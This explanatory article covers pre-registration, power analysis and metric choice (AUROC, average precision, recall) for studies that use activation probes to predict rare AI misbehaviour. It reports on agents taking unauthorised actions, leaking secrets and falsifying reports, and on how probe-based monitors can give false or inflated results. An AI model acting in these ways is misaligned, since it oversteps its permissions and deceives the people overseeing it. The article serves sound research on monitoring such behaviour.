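# Pre-registration and power analysis for interpretability studies of rare events

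## Why small gains on rare events are hard to confirm

Pre-registration means writing down, before any results exist, what a study will test, how it will test it and what result will count as success. Power analysis means calculating, also beforehand, how much data the study needs for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Both are familiar in medicine and psychology but newer to interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside AI models. They matter most when the event being studied is rare and the expected improvement is small. This is usually the case for researchers who hope to predict from a language model's internal state that it is about to deceive someone or overstep its permissions.

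### Probes and what researchers want from them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A model with 40 layers that reads 1,000 tokens produces 40,000 such lists, so anyone who wants to use them has to choose a layer and a position (one token, or a rule for combining several).

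A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. The name goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many locations: they take a reading and do not disturb the model. A linear probe computes

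score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and position, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. Early work on text models, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews, mostly asked whether a model represents some linguistic property. Safety researchers now train probes on behaviour. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one AI agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret that its operator had told it to keep. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the target had produced any of its reply, and scored how likely that reply was to leak the secret. On a second model, which reasons privately before it answers, another probe scored every token of the reasoning and kept the highest value.

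Probes are appealing for monitoring agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as file systems and email. OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra partly because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) cites this as one motive for its work, and notes that present oversight relies on the agent's requests for human approval and the text that a monitor reads, both of which the agent controls. Probes instead read the agent's activations, which it does not write. They also need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could match language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has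 since put probes into its Gemini products to catch misuse.

A study also needs a separate measure of whether the activations add anything to what a good reader could predict from the text.

### AUROC and incremental AUROC

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A positive case is an example in which the rare behaviour occurred. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC is calculated by comparing every positive case with every negative one and averaging the results, with 1 for a correct order, ½ for a tie and 0 for a wrong order. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives this formula.

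Seven invented runs of an agent are enough to do it by hand.

| Run | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.70 |
| B | positive | 0.35 |
| C | negative | 0.60 |
| D | negative | 0.40 |
| E | negative | 0.30 |
| F | negative | 0.20 |
| G | negative | 0.10 |

Two positives and five negatives make ten pairs. Run A outranks all five negatives and scores 5 points. Run B outranks E, F and G and scores 3. The AUROC is 8/10, or 0.80.

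If run B's score alone rises to 0.50, B also passes run D and the AUROC rises to 0.90. At exactly 0.40, B ties with D and the AUROC is 0.85. If B drops to 0.05, below every negative, the AUROC falls to 0.50, even though A still ranks first. A single negative has less influence. If B keeps its original score and G rises from 0.10 to 0.80, two of the ten pairs become misordered and the AUROC falls to 0.60. Each positive carries half of the total weight because there are only two, and adding a thousand negatives would not change that share.

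AUROC describes the whole ranking, not performance at any one alarm threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 56.8% of positive runs at a threshold set to falsely flag 2% of neutral turns.

Incremental AUROC is the change in AUROC from adding the activation signal to the comparator, measured on the same cases. The comparator is a predictor without access to activations, which the probe has to improve on. Suppose the comparator is a text classifier that produced the scores in the table, and adding the probe's score as an input raises run B from 0.35 to 0.50 and changes no other score. Run B now ranks above one more run, and that single change raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, so the incremental AUROC is 0.10.

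Testing whether a probe adds to a text classifier is different from testing whether it beats one. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* says that a new medical marker should be tested by comparing the old predictors with the old and new together. A probe can beat the text classifier and still add little to it if both pick up the same information, and a weaker probe can add a good deal if it picks up something else. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, report both comparisons for predicting whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Their probe alone reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier on features of the text. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. The combination can also do worse than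 text alone on fresh data. When Fayyazi and colleagues combined activations with text to predict false reports by agents, the combination scored 0.04 below the text classifier.

### Chance, power and two kinds of analysis

Any such figure is estimated from a sample of cases, and a different sample would give a different result. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value because of this sampling variation alone. Roughly 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value.

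In statistics, a false positive is a study that reports a gain where none exists. (People also use the term for a detector firing on a harmless run, but "false alarm" is clearer for that.) Researchers commonly set their test to produce a false positive 5% of the time when there is no gain.

Power is the probability that the planned test succeeds if the true gain equals the target effect, the gain that the study is designed to detect. A study with low power is likely to miss a real gain, and its results are also misleading or uninformative. If the standard error is as large as the true gain, and the test requires an estimate about two standard errors above zero, the test succeeds about one time in six. When it succeeds, the estimate is about twice the true gain or more, because a smaller estimate would not have passed. The researcher learns almost nothing from a failure, because the test was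 likely to fail whether or not the gain was real.

These error rates hold only for a test that the researcher chose without looking at the outcomes, which is why researchers distinguish exploratory from confirmatory analysis. In exploratory analysis, the researcher searches the data freely, tries variants and follows up promising results to arrive at a hypothesis. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, on data that played no part in suggesting it. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, see no need to pre-register exploratory work, but want authors to mark which parts of a study are exploratory and which are confirmatory. The problem arises when a paper presents a result found by searching as if it had been planned.

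### The running example

An AI agent does office work with access to files, messages and permissions. In 2% of its runs, it takes an unauthorised action. A text comparator reads everything visible before the action and predicts, with an AUROC of 0.80, which runs will include one. A researcher has trained a probe and asks whether adding its score to the comparator raises the AUROC by 0.03.

The numbers are invented but realistic. In Fayyazi and colleagues' confirmation runs, four open-weight models broke an authorisation rule in 13%, 5%, 3% and 2% of episodes after reading the fact that ruled out the action. The baseline and the gain are close to those that Subhnil and colleagues measured, though the outcome they studied, a wrong answer, is far more common than 2%.

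Three difficulties stand between the researcher and an answer: few positives, a small gain over a strong comparator, and many possible analyses.

A thousand runs yield about 20 positive cases and 980 negatives. The AUROC is the average, over the positives, of the share of negatives that each one outscores. If one of the 20 positives climbs from above 40% of the negatives to above all of them, the AUROC rises by 0.6/20, or 0.03. A single run can therefore produce or cancel the entire effect that the study is looking for. Published test sets are often about this size. Raghav's contained 38 leaking calls for one model and 26 for the other. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set a minimum of 40 positive cases before running a test on prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads), got 38, and labelled the result as insufficiently supported. Training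 also uses positive cases, which leaves fewer for testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, say that work on rare misalignment normally has a handful of positives and thousands of negatives.

A comparator that already ranks most cases correctly leaves little to improve. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes this pattern in medicine, where a marker with a statistically significant link to the disease often barely raises the AUROC of a good existing model. Text is also a strong comparator when researchers train a classifier on it properly. On the larger test set, Raghav's probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, a simple word-count classifier trained on the same labelled calls reached 0.96, and an untrained text monitor reached 0.75. With at most 38 positives,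 the ranks of one or two calls could account for the 0.02 difference between the probe and the word-count classifier. Fayyazi and colleagues pre-registered a comparison between their probe and a trained text classifier at the moment before the action. The probe led by 0.007, and the difference did not pass the test. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a study of monitors for tool-using agents, a trained text baseline matched the probes.

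A study can detect a small gain if it has enough events. In *Incremental value of renal, metabolic, and inflammatory markers*, kidney measurements raised the AUROC of a model for cardiovascular disease by only 0.0046, but with 4,222 events the 95% interval (0.0031 to 0.0062) excluded zero. In *Benchmarking inflammation-nutrition and TyG-related indices for 5-year mortality risk in adults*, blood markers raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.835, a gain about four times as large, but the study could not distinguish it from chance.

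The more analyses a researcher can choose from, the more likely it is that at least one will show a gain by chance. If the researcher can read the probe at any of 40 layers and five token positions, there are 200 versions of the study, even before restricting it to a slice of the data such as runs under attack. If the probe adds nothing, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will still pass in about ten of the 200 on average. Actual studies involve a similar range of choices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares five probes at eleven positions, with a layer chosen for each position, alongside two other ways of reading activations. It also puts 12 neutral directions through the same layer selection, which shows roughly how high a score the selection can produce by itself. *Why2Speak* (2026) instead chooses layers using only the training data, because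 picking the best layer on the evaluation set gives optimistic estimates.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how far an unrestricted search can go wrong. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the many comparisons they ran. The interpretability version uses a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. An uncorrected search across its layers, using 300 film-review sentences, still found activations that correlated with whether the review was favourable. A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes that false result, but it also requires stronger evidence from each analysis, and 20 positive cases provide little evidence to begin with. With so few positives,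 the largest of 200 estimated gains can easily exceed 0.03 by chance, so the search may well return a spurious gain larger than the real one.

### Where pre-registration comes from

Medicine faced the problem first, when trials went unpublished and researchers picked outcomes after seeing the data. According to *Compliance of clinical trial registries with the World Health Organization*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors took up trial registration in 2004, after failures in reporting the harms of antidepressants. Its member journals would accept a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if the investigators had registered it by the day the first participant joined. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* explains that the entry had to state the hypothesis, the primary outcome and the target number of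 subjects. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites a review in which only 3% of trials were registered in time in 2009, and 21% in 2013. Psychology took up the idea after its reproducibility crisis of the early 2010s. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) list selecting analyses for positive results among the causes, and cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting. Researchers began to file time-stamped plans on public websites. Some journals went further with registered reports, in which, before anyone runs the experiment, reviewers judge the question and methods and the journal commits to publishing.

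## Fixing the outcome, the comparator and the metric

In the running example, a researcher asks whether a probe raises the AUROC of a text comparator by 0.03. The answer depends on what counts as an unauthorised action, who labels the runs, at which token the researcher reads the probe, and how much text the comparator receives at that moment. A researcher who settles these choices after seeing the scores has many chances to find a version with a gain, so the plan has to settle them before then.

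### Defining and labelling a positive case

The plan needs a rule for what counts as an "unauthorised action", ideally one that a program can apply to the logs. The rule has to classify borderline runs, such as those in which an agent tries to open a forbidden file but gets an error, or opens it because the instructions were ambiguous.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, used a rule of this kind. Their monitors had to detect whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer, so they ran each question with and without the intervention. A case was positive if the model gave the targeted answer only with the intervention. They dropped every case where the model resisted, so the negatives were cases where the model gave the targeted answer even without the intervention. A monitor that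 separates those two groups well might still be poor at telling a swayed model from one that resisted. The exclusion rule therefore belongs in the plan next to the rule for positives.

When a program can't determine whether the event occurred, people or a language model must label the runs, and even small error rates substantially distort the results. Suppose a labeller finds all 20 true positives in 1,000 runs but also wrongly flags 1% of the 980 negatives. That adds about ten false positives, so a third of the runs labelled positive are wrong. If the errors are random, the comparator's measured AUROC falls from 0.80 to about 0.70, and a true gain of 0.03 shrinks to 0.02.

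Labelling errors may not be random. A language model that labels transcripts may respond to the same suspicious wording as the text comparator, which makes the comparator look better than it is and leaves less for the probe to add. Labellers should not see the probe's score or the comparator's. The first labeller flagged only about 30 runs here, so a second person can also check them all in little time and remove most of the wrongly flagged ones.

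### Reading the probe and the text at the same moment

Raghav's probe used activations from the prompt, before the target model had written any of its reply, so it tested whether activations help to forecast behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues applied theirs after the whole interaction, including the model's answer, which tests whether activations help to recognise behaviour that has already occurred. Recognising behaviour is usually easier than forecasting it, so a study should not present a gain in one as a gain in the other.

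In the running example, the researcher could read the probe at the last token before the agent starts writing the command that carries out the action. The comparator then receives all the text up to that token: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the results of earlier commands, and the agent's written reasoning if a real monitor would have it. If the researcher reads the probe ten tokens later, when the agent has already written the name of the forbidden file, the comparator needs those ten tokens too. Otherwise part of the probe's gain over the comparator comes from the extra text.

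Negative runs contain no unauthorised action, so the researcher also has to specify in the plan where to read them. If the researcher reads positives just before a file command and negatives at the end of the run, a probe can score well by recognising file commands. One solution is to score every command in every run and keep each run's highest score, using the same rule for the probe and the comparator.

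Researchers do not need to save activations during the original runs. Oldfield and colleagues reconstructed them by feeding the recorded text back through the model, and monitors trained on the reconstructed activations performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live ones.

The choice of comparator can matter more than anything about the probe. Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors to predict what a model had done in an original interaction, using the model's internal state after that interaction. They then trained equivalent monitors to make the same prediction using the same model's internal state when it processed an altered version of the transcript.

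| Predictor | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| Monitor with no training | 0.64–0.80 |
| Trained monitor, paraphrased transcript | 0.87–0.91 |
| Gap between the scores that the model gave its two possible answers | 0.92–0.96 |
| Trained monitor, same words packed into one user message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Trained monitor, same transcript with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Trained monitor, original transcript | 0.96–0.98 |

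Access to the original computation appears to add between 0.17 and 0.32 compared with the untrained monitor, but it adds at most 0.014 compared with the strongest altered version. Most of the apparent benefit comes from training and from having the model read roughly the same words, rather than from the original computation. Raghav's trained word-count classifier and untrained text monitor differed in a similar way.

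A fair comparator therefore gets the same labelled cases and the same amount of tuning as the probe. The plan should also specify whether the comparator may use the model's output probabilities. They are easier to obtain than a probe and do nearly as well as the trained monitors in the table, although they are not text.

### Why a high AUROC for the probe alone is not enough

One audit examined a probe for whether a language model believes that someone is monitoring it. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored contexts with an AUROC of 1.00, but the contexts differed only by a single prompt tag. Removing that tag lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while removing a random span of the same length barely changed it. The probe had learned to detect the tag. A one-line program that searches the prompt for the tag would also score 1.00, so the probe's incremental AUROC over that program is zero.

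A gain can also vanish when the comparison includes other good methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes built on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as a much larger set of features, few of them active at once. Researchers hoped these features would match human concepts and so improve probes, especially when data are scarce. The study used 113 classification datasets to compare these probes with five standard methods that read the activations directly, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

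For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then repeated this with sparse-autoencoder probes among the options. On large, balanced training sets, they picked a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. They also varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% and found no average improvement at any share. Sparse-autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, so reporting only those datasets could have made the probes look like an improvement.

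All the methods in that comparison had access to activations, so it tested whether one way of reading activations adds to others. A study of whether activations add information beyond the text also needs a comparator that uses only the text.

### What activations can add to the text

There is a simple argument that activations can add nothing. Write x for all the text that the model has processed so far, h for its activations and Y for whether it will misbehave. The model's weights are fixed, so x determines h. Once a predictor has x, learning h tells it nothing new:

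P(Y = 1 | x, h) = P(Y = 1 | x)

Random sampling of words does not give the activations h any information beyond the input x, because the words already chosen are part of x and the random choices still to come are not in h. The only exception is tiny numerical differences between computers, which no monitor is built to use.

The argument holds only if the comparator has all of x and is an ideal predictor, one that extracts everything relevant from x. If the comparator lacks the operator's instructions or the agent's private reasoning, activations can carry information about the missing text, although showing the comparator that text may be a simpler remedy. An ideal predictor would also have to work out what the model computes from x, and a classifier trained on a few dozen positive cases cannot do this even approximately.

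*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a signal with no new information still improves a limited predictor. A quantity O equals −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The event T happens with probability 0.73 when O is −1 or 1, and 0.50 when O is 0. The predictions of a logistic regression on O cannot fall and then rise as O increases, so the best it can do is predict 0.65 every time. Adding R = O² as a second input provides no new information, because R can be calculated from O, but it lets the regression predict T as well as possible. The AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.61.

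A probe may produce a real gain because the language model has already condensed thousands of words into a few useful quantities, which the probe reads off. This helps someone building a monitor that needs little compute, but it does not show that the agent's activations contain something a careful reader of the transcript could never find. A study can claim that adding the probe's score improved a particular text classifier trained on a stated number of cases. A stronger text classifier may remove the gain, so the plan must specify the comparator exactly.

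### An audit with a known answer

Limited predictors can also make the analysis show a gain when the added signal is useless. Liang and colleagues measured how often this happens, using a test in which they knew there was no real gain.

One study examined vision transformers, image-recognition models that produce routing signals, such as which of several sub-networks processes an image or how much a layer draws on earlier layers. Adding these signals to the model's confidence often seems to improve predictions of whether its answer is correct, so researchers commonly conclude that routing contains information about errors that the confidence lacks.

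To test that inference, Liang and colleagues took six trained models and 10,000 images for each, and split the images in half. On one half, they fitted a formula that predicts from the model's confidence alone how likely its answer is to be correct. On the other half, they kept the real confidence and routing values but replaced the record of which answers were correct with random labels, drawn using the probabilities from the frozen formula. The new labels depend only on confidence, so routing cannot add any information about them.

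They then ran the usual comparison on the new labels. One probe received confidence plus routing, and the other received confidence plus a block of zeros so that both had the same number of inputs. They scored the probes by log loss, which penalises a predictor according to how little probability it gave to what happened (measured in units called nats), and by the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probability. They counted the result as a gain if the 95% intervals for the improvements in both scores lay above zero.

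The test showed a gain in 308 of 600 trials (51%) when the probe was a small neural network, and in none when it was logistic regression. Across the six models, with 100 trials each, the neural network's count ranged from 8 to 100. Giving the comparator richer summaries of the model's output reduced the problem but did not remove it. Over all 1,920 neural-network trials, the test showed 528 gains. Comparing real routing with shuffled routing, a common safeguard, still produced 308 gains.

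The cause was a default setting that saved the version of each neural network with the best accuracy on validation data, while the study scored the probes by log loss. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so the software often kept an early version of the confidence-only probe whose probabilities were still poor. The routing probe tended to stop later and looked better by comparison. Liang and colleagues trained each network for 100 rounds and took the versions with the best accuracy and the best log loss from the same run. Choosing by accuracy gave 50 false gains in 120 trials, and choosing by log loss gave none. In a second implementation, the counts were 83 and zero. When they replaced routing with random numbers, choosing by accuracy still gave 80 false gains.

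Fixing the setting did not make the comparison sensitive enough to be useful. Liang and colleagues created artificial routing signals that carried a known amount of information and tested whether the corrected neural-network comparison could detect them. In each of two settings, it detected a signal of about 0.005 nats in none of 20 trials and a signal twice as strong in at most one.

A different test did better. It reassigns the real routing values among the images, based on an estimate of which values usually accompany which outputs. It refits the probe on 79 such reassignments and detects a signal if the true assignment gives a larger gain than nearly all of them. With the corrected neural network, this test detected the weaker signal in 11 and 10 of 20 trials. With logistic regression, it detected a 0.010-nat signal in all 200 trials in both settings, but a 0.001-nat signal in only 32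 and 51 of 200. On the useless routing signals, it reported a gain in 1.5% of trials.

The better test found evidence in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and output summary when applied to the true record of correct answers. All 12 came from five of the 22 families, and those five shared one architecture. Eight of the 12 remained when Liang and colleagues changed how they estimated the link between routing and outputs. None reliably beat a block of random numbers of the same size. The plain comparison had shown gains of up to 0.069 nats on the same models, many times larger than the signals the better test could detect. But no family passed all the checks that the team had fixed in advance.

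These were image models, scored by log loss and Brier score rather than AUROC. AUROC ignores whether probabilities are too high or too low overall, so the same fault may harm it less. Choosing a probe by accuracy would still be a mistake in the running example, where a classifier that never predicts an unauthorised action is right 98% of the time.

The researcher can copy the method directly by adjusting the text comparator's predicted probabilities so that they average 2%, drawing artificial labels from them, and running the complete analysis with the real activations. The researcher then repeats the draw and the analysis a few hundred times. Because the labels depend only on the comparator's output, a rate of "gains" well above the intended 5% points to a fault in the analysis. The researcher can then add a signal of known strength to test whether the same analysis can detect a real one.

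### How the gain depends on the signal

"Activation signal" is also too vague for a plan. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, report two very different gains from one study of steering, in which a researcher changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. They wanted to predict whether strong steering would shift a target answer and whether it would damage other answers.

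The baseline used the model's original preference between the possible answers, together with facts such as the dataset, the layer and the steering method. Adding measurements of the steering direction itself, such as how well it separated examples of the desired answer from examples of its alternative, raised the AUROC by an average of 0.0021 across all models, outcomes and data splits. Adding the model's response to a weak push instead raised it by 0.1774.

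Both results could be summarized as showing that internal signals improve prediction, but they come from different kinds of measurement. Measuring the response to a weak push means altering the model's activations and running it again, so it resembles a small trial of the outcome being predicted. The measurements that added 0.0021 are closer to an ordinary probe, which only reads activations. The choice of outcome also mattered. A further set of measurements, describing the geometry of the direction, raised the AUROC by 0.035 for one outcome and lowered it by 0.033 for another. A researcher free to choose the signal and the outcome after seeing the results could have reported almost any result in that range.

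### AUROC, average precision and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The remaining choice is the metric. AUROC weights every positive case equally, wherever it ranks, and does not depend on prevalence.

Average precision mainly reflects the top of the ranking. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and average precision is the mean of the precisions obtained by setting the alarm threshold at each positive case's score in turn. In the seven-run table in the previous section, run A is flagged first, with a precision of 1. Lowering the threshold to run B's score flags four runs, two of them positive, so the precision there is 0.5 and the average precision is 0.75. Unlike the AUROC, average precision depends on prevalence. If there were ten copies of every negative, run B's precision would drop to 2/22 and the average precision to 0.55, while the AUROC would stay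 at 0.80.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at one threshold. The researcher sets that threshold to flag, say, 1% of negatives and measures the share of positives flagged. Prevalence does not affect this share, but it does affect what share of the flagged cases are false positives.

The metrics can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a test set has 20 positives and 980 negatives, and the comparator ranks ten of the positives above 965 negatives and the other ten above only 602. The table shows two ways a probe could help.

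| | AUROC | Average precision | Recall at 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator alone | 0.799 | 0.146 | 0% |
| Low-ranked positives each pass 59 more negatives | 0.830 | 0.150 | 0% |
| High-ranked positives each pass 10 more negatives | 0.805 | 0.261 | 50% |

The first improvement reaches the researcher's target of 0.03 but catches no additional cases at that threshold, while the second catches half of the unauthorised actions even though it barely changes the AUROC.

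*Is the new model better?* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports such a conflict in a comparison of two models that predict ovarian failure after childhood cancer. Among 875 survivors, 50 of whom had the condition, the newer model had a lower AUROC than the older one (0.94 against 0.96) but a higher average precision (0.68 against 0.46). The newer model placed 37 women in its highest-risk group, and 30 of them had the condition. The older model placed 13 women in that group, and 6 of them had it.

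Zhou and colleagues show why this happens. Changes in AUROC and in average precision are both weighted averages of how many more negatives rank below the positives at each level of the ranking. AUROC weights all levels equally, while average precision gives more weight to the top, and this emphasis grows as the event becomes rarer. Zhou and colleagues recommend average precision for identifying a high-risk group, especially when events are rare.

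AUROC has a serious weakness as a metric for monitoring agents. Someone has to review every alarm, so a monitor can flag only a small share of ordinary runs, but AUROC mostly measures performance at thresholds lower than anyone would use. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, for example, had a high AUROC but missed many positive runs.

The argument for AUROC is that it gives steadier estimates from few positives. With 20 positives, recall moves in steps of five percentage points, and a true recall of 50% has a standard error of 11 points. The threshold is also unstable because it depends on the few highest-scoring negatives. In the table above, the comparator alone would have had a recall of 50% instead of zero if the sample had happened to miss six of the 15 negatives at the top. With the same 20 positives, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06 by a standard approximation.

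Average precision is also less stable than AUROC. For one outcome that Jing and colleagues predicted, the 95% interval was 0.810 to 0.838 for AUROC and 0.298 to 0.412 for average precision, about four times as wide, even with roughly 3,000 positives. Oldfield and colleagues tested four models. For one of them, the results of the monitor trained on the original transcript varied over five runs by about 0.01 in AUROC and 0.04 in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. For the other three, neither measure varied by more than about 0.01.

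This reply has limits, because whether a study can detect a gain depends on the size of the gain relative to its standard error, and a probe that mainly improves the top of the ranking may raise recall by far more than it raises AUROC. In the last row of the table, a study based on AUROC would almost certainly miss the improvement. Average precision has a further drawback for studies that collect extra positives, because it depends on the proportion of positives in the test set. An alarm that catches 50% of positives and flags 1% of negatives has a precision of about 50% when 2% of runs are positive, and 98% when half of them are. Average precision measured on an enriched test set therefore does not apply to real use without correction.

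The researcher should name one primary metric that matches the claim the study is meant to support. If the claim is that a monitor will catch more cases at a given false-alarm rate, the primary metric is recall at that rate. Average precision suits a team that reviews cases from the top of a ranked list, provided the test set has the same prevalence as real use. If the study cannot collect enough positives for either metric, AUROC can be primary, but the claim must then be about ranking rather than catching more cases.

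For the running example, the plan could name incremental AUROC as the primary metric and list average precision and recall at a 1% false-positive rate as secondary ones, each with its interval. If the AUROC gain fails its test but recall improves, the main claim has failed, and the improvement in recall becomes a hypothesis for another study.

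## Choosing the size of gain the study must detect

The plan for the running example now names incremental AUROC as the primary metric, but it doesn't justify the target gain of 0.03. The target determines how many positive cases the study needs and what a failed test will mean, so the researcher has to explain why they chose 0.03 rather than 0.01 or 0.10.

### Three candidates for the target

A researcher could design a study to detect the smallest gain that would matter, the gain they expect, or the smallest gain their sample size allows. In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens recommends considering all three but prefers to base the power calculation on the first, known as the smallest effect size of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, in which patients rate their lower back pain on a 100 mm line. They report feeling slightly better, rather than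 the same, once the rating moves by 9 mm, so a trial can treat 9 mm as the smallest difference that matters.

Only the smallest useful gain depends on how the result will be used. A study with high power to detect a gain of that size will probably find any gain worth having, so failing to find one is evidence against it. Suppose instead that the researcher expects a gain of 0.06 and plans for 80% power at that size. The study needs a smaller sample, but if the true gain is 0.03, it will miss it about seven times in ten.

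Guidance for clinical trials is less strict. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (2018) recommends a difference that key stakeholders consider "realistic or important", which would let an expected effect set the target. Expectations matter when deciding whether to run the study. If nobody believes that a probe could add 0.03 to a strong text comparator, the money is better spent elsewhere, but the gain that counts as useful should stay the same.

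The gain that a sample can detect depends only on the data and the test, but people use the phrase for two different numbers. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* deals with the smallest estimate that can reach statistical significance, about 1.96 standard errors. The other, the minimum detectable effect, is the smallest true effect that the test would find with a stated power. At the usual 80% power, it is about 2.8 standard errors. If the standard error is 0.02, the two numbers are 0.039 and 0.056, and an estimate of 0.03 would not be significant even if it equaled the true gain.

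*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) compared minimum detectable effects with the improvements claimed in papers on language processing. One popular benchmark, which tests whether models can tell if two sentences are paraphrases, has 1,725 test examples. A new model would have to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. On a benchmark with 390,965 examples, the minimum detectable effect was 0.11 points and the average claimed improvement was 0.36 points.

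Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, proposes that researchers in fields with no agreed standard fall back on treating the smallest effect their resources can reliably detect as the smallest one worth examining. But this gives smaller studies a looser standard. With a standard error of 0.02, the researcher would call gains below 0.056 not worth examining, and with a standard error of 0.04, the cutoff would rise to 0.11. A researcher who can collect only 20 positive cases should keep the target at 0.03 and admit that the study has little power to detect it.

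### Why significant gains from small studies are too large

The expected gain usually comes from an earlier study, and published estimates tend to be too high. Suppose the true gain is 0.03 and many teams test for it, each requiring a 95% interval entirely above zero. An estimate passes only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The table assumes that estimates are normally distributed around the true gain.

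| Standard error | Smallest estimate that passes | Chance of passing | Average estimate among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 85% | 0.033 |
| 0.02 | 0.039 | 32% | 0.052 |
| 0.03 | 0.059 | 17% | 0.075 |
| 0.06 | 0.118 | 7% | 0.144 |

With a standard error of 0.03, the teams that succeed report gains averaging 2.5 times the true gain of 0.03, although none of them has made a mistake. The teams that fail get an average of 0.021, and all the estimates together average 0.03. If only the successes are published, readers see an average gain of about 0.075.

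Statisticians call this exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude. A significant estimate with the wrong sign is a type S error. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) gives a low-powered example in which estimates averaged five times the true effect and the type S error rate was 6%. In the last row of the table, about one in eleven significant results would wrongly indicate that the probe makes prediction worse. Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, warns that a significant result from a low-powered study can seem especially convincing, because the study appears to have detected the effect despite its low power.

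A researcher who took 0.075 as the target would collect about a sixth of the positive cases needed to detect 0.03, as the next section explains. Lakens gives the example of a published comparison of three groups. Based on the reported result, a follow-up would need 17 participants per group for 80% power, but correcting for selective publication raises that number to 73. The same bias can arise within a single team that follows up only on pilots with encouraging results.

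### Working out the target from use

A monitoring team needs to know how many unauthorised actions it will catch and how many harmless runs it will have to review. Converting a gain in AUROC into those numbers requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that positives and negatives both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and that the average positive scores d standard deviations higher than the average negative. Then

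AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

recall at false-positive rate f = Φ(d − z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the threshold, in standard deviations above the average negative, that flags a share f of negatives. It is 1.645 for 5% and 2.326 for 1%. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score does.

An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to d = 1.19 and an AUROC of 0.83 to d = 1.35. This increase raises recall from about 32% to 38% at a 5% false-positive rate, and from about 13% to 16% at a 1% rate.

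At a prevalence of 2%, 10,000 runs contain 200 positives and 9,800 negatives. Flagging 5% of the negatives produces 490 false alarms, and adding the probe raises detections from 65 to 77. At the stricter threshold, which flags 1% of the negatives, there are 98 false alarms, and detections rise from 26 to 33.

Whether 12 more detections justify installing a probe depends on how else the team could get them. The text comparator alone could catch the same 77 runs if the team lowered its threshold, but false alarms would rise from 490 to about 670. The probe therefore saves about 180 reviews per 10,000 runs. If each review takes ten minutes, that is 30 hours of work, which the team can weigh against the cost of running and maintaining the probe.

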